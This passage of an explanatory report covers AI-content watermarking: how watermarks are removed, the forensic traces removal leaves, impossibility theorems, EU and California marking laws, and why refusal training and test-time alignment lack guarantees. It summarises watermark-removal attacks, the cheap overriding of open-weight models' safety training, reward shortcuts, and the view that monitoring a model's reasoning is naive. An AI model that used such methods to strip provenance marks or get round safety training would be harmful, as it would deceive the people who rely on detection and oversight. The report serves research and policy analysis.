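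Researchers are still developing image watermarks. Tree-Ring needs access to the generation process, which operators of closed models do not give to outsiders. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) presents a method that works without this access by selecting among complete candidate images, and tests it on models including OpenAI's GPT Image.

### Traces of removal

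Removing a watermark may leave detectable traces in the picture. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate classifier for each of six removers. Each classifier flagged at least 99% of its remover's output at a false positive rate of about 1%. Of 750 pictures they checked from five of the removers, only one had lost its watermark, stayed close to its original and gone undetected by the classifier. Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, independently detected traces of every removal method they tested, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

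These findings are compatible with the removal theorem because the theorem compares a watermarked and an unwatermarked picture after both have gone through the same removal, whereas the classifiers compare processed pictures with unprocessed ones. A trace can reveal how someone processed a picture, but it does not prove that the picture was AI-made, since a genuine photograph put through the same remover would pick up similar traces.

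The classifiers are post-hoc detectors, so Wang's objection about distribution shift applies to them too. Each one learns to recognise a known remover, and a new remover may leave different traces. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for 23 kinds of processing, with 100 processed images for each. On average, these caught between 83% and 88% of processed images at a 1% false positive rate, and they did worse on watermarks absent from the training data. Compression, which often happens when people share pictures, also weakens the traces. For one remover, it cut the share of images that Goonatilake and Ateniese caught to 70%.

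Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, in an idealised model, a remover could leave no traces. It would have to preserve the content of the picture and resample the remaining detail from the distribution of clean images. Existing removers fall well short of this, but the proof means that defenders cannot count on removers always leaving traces.

### Watermarks in the Sand

In his course, Wang lists the removal theorem next to a second impossibility result, from *Watermarks in the Sand* by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023). Their theorem applies to text as well as images, and to semantic watermarks as well as pixel-level ones, because it doesn't limit how much the watermark changes the output. It instead assumes that the attacker can judge how well an output answers the prompt, and can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality. It also assumes that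 repeated changes can lead from any good answer to any other within a practical number of steps.

The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality has not fallen, and repeats. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the key, so the detector flags it only about as often as it would flag unwatermarked work. The low false positive rate that protects honest writers therefore also leaves many good, unflagged answers for the attacker to reach. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "strong" watermarking, which no efficient attacker can remove without significantly reducing quality, is impossible under these assumptions.

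The two theorems also differ in what the attacker has to preserve. Zhao and colleagues require the redrawn picture to stay close to the original. Zhang and colleagues require only that the quality stay the same, so a student could turn a watermarked essay into a different one that would get the same grade. They tested their attack on three text watermarks. For Unigram-Watermark, the average z-score fell from 8.2 to 1.5. GPT-4 rated the original texts slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that comparison covers only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

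The assumption most open to doubt is that small changes connect the good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a watermark needs many good answers to choose from, so text that allows no changes can't carry one. But even a large set of good answers may fall into groups that are hard to connect through small changes. For instance, it is hard to turn one sonnet into another a phrase at a time if every version in between has to scan and rhyme. An attacker with a second capable model could avoid the problem by asking it for a new sonnet, but Zhang and colleagues wanted a result that holds even without such a model.

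They also expect better models to help attackers, because a stronger model can judge quality more reliably and follow more demanding prompts. In their thought experiment, a user adds an arbitrary condition so restrictive that only one good answer meets it, which leaves the model no freedom to embed a watermark.

### Why the text guarantees still hold

Neither impossibility result contradicts the proof that Unigram-Watermark survives edits. That proof holds even if the attacker knows everything, including the green list, but it limits how many tokens the attacker changes. The image theorem limits how much the watermark changes the picture, and its attacker needs no knowledge of the key or the scheme but may alter every pixel. In the DwtDctSvd example, noise on the pixels would move the picture about 1,000 times as far as the watermark did, before the model starts to redraw it. An attacker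 with similar freedom over a text could replace every word, and the theorem on edits gives no guarantee in that case. Zhang and colleagues accept that such limited guarantees may be possible where strong watermarks are not. They call a watermark "weak" if it withstands only a specified set of changes.

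## What the results mean for policy that relies on watermarks and safety training

Wang's fullest statement on policy is in the *SoK* survey (Zhao et al., revised June 2025), which he wrote with thirteen co-authors. They call watermarking "not a silver bullet" but useful against misinformation, scams and cheating. They find the laws on marking AI content vague and, quoting another group's report, ask that laws "align with the capabilities and limitations of current watermarking technology".

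### What the laws demand

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them. The marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in June gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, so the duty now covers them too. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on how to comply. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

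California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. Large providers must put a hidden disclosure in this content and offer the public a tool that detects it. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026.

| Property | EU, Article 50 | California, SB 942 | What theorems cover |
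|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | No theorem needed |
| Detectability | Required | Required, through a public tool | For text, bounds on both error rates, though the bound on misses helps only with open-ended writing |
| Robustness | Where feasible | Where feasible | For text, a limited number of token edits; for images, mainly limits on what is possible |
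| Interoperability | Where feasible | Must follow industry standards | Nothing |

Neither law sets a maximum false positive rate, although that is the property theory supports best. California's law also leaves out text, for which Wang and his co-authors proved that a watermark can withstand some editing. It does cover images, for which they proved a theorem about removing watermarks.

The impossibility results help interpret the words "technically feasible". A regulator could not reasonably demand an image watermark that survives every attack, or a text watermark that survives a complete rewrite. But these theorems are no excuse for a watermark that is lost when someone compresses or crops the image, since at least one recent watermark survives both.

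A provider can also mark content without a watermark, for example by attaching a signed record of its origin to the file. The AI Act's explanatory text mentions "cryptographic methods" alongside watermarks. A signed record can be very hard to forge, but it is easy to lose, because a screenshot of an image doesn't include it.

### Who may run the detector

California's public tool bears on who should have the right to run a detector, a question the survey leaves open. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker with repeated access to a detector can keep changing the content until the detector no longer finds the watermark. A detailed score reveals more than a yes-or-no result. The theorem on edits to Unigram-Watermark still holds against such an attacker, but forgers can also use a public detector to check whether they have succeeded.

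Robustness makes one kind of forgery easy. Someone can change a few words in a genuine answer from a watermarked model to make it defamatory, and if the watermark survives, the detector will attribute the altered text to the model. The survey's solution is to run two tests on the same watermarked content. A robust test would find AI-made material even after editing, while an attribution test would accept only an exact match and so could support an accusation against the company behind the model. Digital signatures would let anyone run the attribution test without being able to forge a match. However, Zhao and colleagues say that existing designs with public attribution lack either strong robustness or practical efficiency.

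California requires the hidden disclosure to name the provider. If someone alters a picture and the disclosure survives, the disclosure will name a company that never produced the picture in that form.

Courts and universities would also need to know when the company chose its key, since the bound on false positives does not hold if the key depends on the text or image under examination. With many existing schemes, a dishonest company could take a user's own drawing and construct a key that makes it look watermarked, so a low false positive rate alone would not protect the user. For some schemes, the survey suggests having companies publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the key in advance without revealing it.

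The survey also warns that if a provider hides a user's ID in a picture and the user posts it anonymously, anyone with access to the detector can link the post to that person.

Zhao and colleagues want providers to agree on a common scheme, because otherwise each company can identify only its own output. According to the website Compliance Hub, signatories to the EU code must make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. Checking a text with more detectors also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a school checks an essay with detectors from 50 providers, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one wrongly flags it could be as high as 1 in 200.

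### Models that anyone can download

Laws that require AI output to be marked are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the step that adds a watermark during generation. The developer can't keep a searchable record of all output either, because it never sees what other people generate with their copies.

The EU Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50, so their providers must still mark the output. In California, providers must require licensees by contract to keep the disclosure, and must revoke the licence of any who disable it. But revoking a licence doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

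The survey suggests training models so that the watermark is part of their weights, and lists this as an unsolved problem. In his final lecture of 2025, Wang also listed it as a direction for research, and added that the watermark must remain detectable after a user trains the model further (fine-tuning). Unigram-Watermark could in principle be built in, since it adds the same constant to the same logits every time. But many models have no constants in their output layer, so an attacker could easily spot the added ones and delete them.

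There are partial results. In 2024, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and two colleagues proposed adding small random numbers to the constants in a model's last layer, which makes some tokens slightly more common in its output. Under assumptions about what an attacker knows, they proved that the attacker cannot remove this watermark. An attacker who also had the unmarked weights could find the random numbers by subtracting those weights from the marked ones. In early 2025, Adam Block and colleagues described GaussMark, which adds random noise to a model's weights and has an exact false positive rate for any text that does not depend on the noise. Their theory of how often it misses watermarked text relies on simplified models.

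Neither result guarantees detection after arbitrary fine-tuning. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues tested existing open-weight watermarks in 2025 and concluded that the marks did not reliably survive common changes such as fine-tuning or merging two models. A marking law can apply to the company that releases a model, but no known theorem ensures that the mark will still be there when somebody misuses the model.

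### Why refusals lack a similar guarantee

Safety training has a similar weakness. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang and his co-authors overrode the safety training of several open-weight models from 2023 with little computation.

An operator can calculate a watermark's chance of a false alarm from its random key, but safety training has no equivalent of that key. Whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning and on what the user does with it, so developers have relied mainly on tests.

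Tests can support a narrow statistical claim. If a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests drawn at random from a large collection, its developer can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 1 in 1,000 requests from that collection. This figure doesn't apply to requests unlike those in the collection, which are what someone trying to break the model will look for. In *Lecture 8 Jailbreaking and Prompt Injection*, Wang (2025) describes the usual defence as adding "patches" for every new attack.

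A law that treats passing a refusal test as proof of safety would give these tests too much weight, especially for open-weight models. Refusal tests are still useful for comparing models and finding faults before release.

### What the test-time alignment paper proves

In September 2026, Wang announced on his homepage that NeurIPS had accepted a paper on test-time alignment, which steers a model while it generates rather than retraining it. The paper is probably *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which Wang co-wrote. It proves how closely a fast method can match an ideal steered model. The method needs only samples from the original model, including samples from intermediate stages of generation.

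The ideal model is defined by a reward function, r, which scores each possible output x. If the original model produces x with probability p(x), the steered model produces it with probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(r(x)/α).

A smaller α steers the model more strongly. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the reward is 1 for a harmless answer and −1 for a harmful one. With α = 0.2, the odds of a harmful answer fall by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly 1 in 2 million.

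Rejection sampling is one way to reach this ideal. At each stage, the software proposes the next piece of output, estimates how well the finished output is likely to score, and accepts pieces with higher estimates more often. To get the probabilities exactly right, it has to compare each estimate with the highest possible score. Most estimates are far lower, so the software rejects nearly every proposal. Madhow and colleagues instead learn a lower baseline for the comparison, which depends on what the model has produced so far. Some proposals will score above the baseline and receive too little weight. The user sets a tolerance for how often this may happen, trading accuracy for speed.

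The main theorem bounds the total variation distance between the fast method's output and that of exact rejection sampling with the same estimates. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two methods give to the same event. The proof assumes that a fixed share of proposals falls below the baseline at every stage, although an appendix relaxes this assumption.

In one experiment, the researchers asked LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion parameters, for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. The reward was the share of first letters it got right. Without steering, the average reward was 0.766. The new method raised it to 0.917 using 1.59 times the usual computation, while exact rejection sampling reached 0.923 using 12.6 times the usual computation. Generating two stories and keeping the better one gave 0.893.

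The theorem doesn't explain this success. The researchers set the tolerance to 0.5, which makes the theorem's bound on total variation distance greater than 1, the maximum possible distance. A smaller tolerance can make the bound informative but requires more computation.

Even an informative bound might be too weak for rare dangers. In the example above, a total variation distance of 1% would still allow slightly more than 1% of answers to be harmful, which is no better than before steering. The estimates of future reward add another error. A separate theorem bounds its effect, but that bound weakens as the steering gets stronger. With the reward and α from the example, it multiplies the estimation error by about 11,000.

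The reward function is the most important gap for safety. If it scores one harmful answer in ten as harmless, those answers will make up about 0.1% of the output, however small α is. Madhow and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the guidance limits their method, and they call such methods "dual use" because a harmful reward can steer them as easily as a good one. Their main experiments cover artificial data, the three-sentence story and polite replies, so they don't show whether the method prevents misuse.

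Researchers have begun to study what happens when the reward is unknown. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) assume a fairly good starting model. (This Wang is Hongao Wang of Purdue University.) They prove that it is possible to learn from data how to give good responses with high probability exactly when the candidate reward functions have a finite alignment dimension, a measure of their complexity. The result concerns learning in principle and does not certify any particular model's refusals.

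### Misuse and larger risks in Wang's course

In his 2025 course, Wang treated catastrophic risk with some scepticism. His lecture on existential threats covered four types of risk from an earlier overview: malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and rogue AI. He remarked that the first three also apply to other technologies. He said that estimates of the probability of catastrophe mostly come from polling people's opinions, and asked whether worrying about a tiny chance of extinction follows the same logic as Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

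Wang commented briefly on proposed safeguards. He called monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent a "surprisingly naïve idea", and summed up the approach of LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, as not building AI agents. He took one technical concern more seriously, giving examples to show that small differences in a reward can produce very different behaviour and that systems often find shortcuts. This concern also applies to the reward in the test-time alignment paper.

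A week later, Wang turned to "more immediate risks", including scams, deepfakes, propaganda, plagiarism, faulty AI code in open-source software, and AI content that contaminates the data for future models. Watermarks could help developers keep AI content out of training data, because most people who post such content have little reason to remove a watermark. Watermarks would help less against scammers, who have a strong reason to remove them or use a model without them, and they wouldn't reveal whether code is faulty.

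In *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)*, Wang left the regulatory side of watermarking to a student presentation titled "Watermarked detected, but so what?" He makes no policy recommendation of his own on his homepage or in his lectures on detectors, watermarks and existential risk. The survey calls for cooperation between companies, legislation and international policy to establish common watermarking standards, but that is a joint position.
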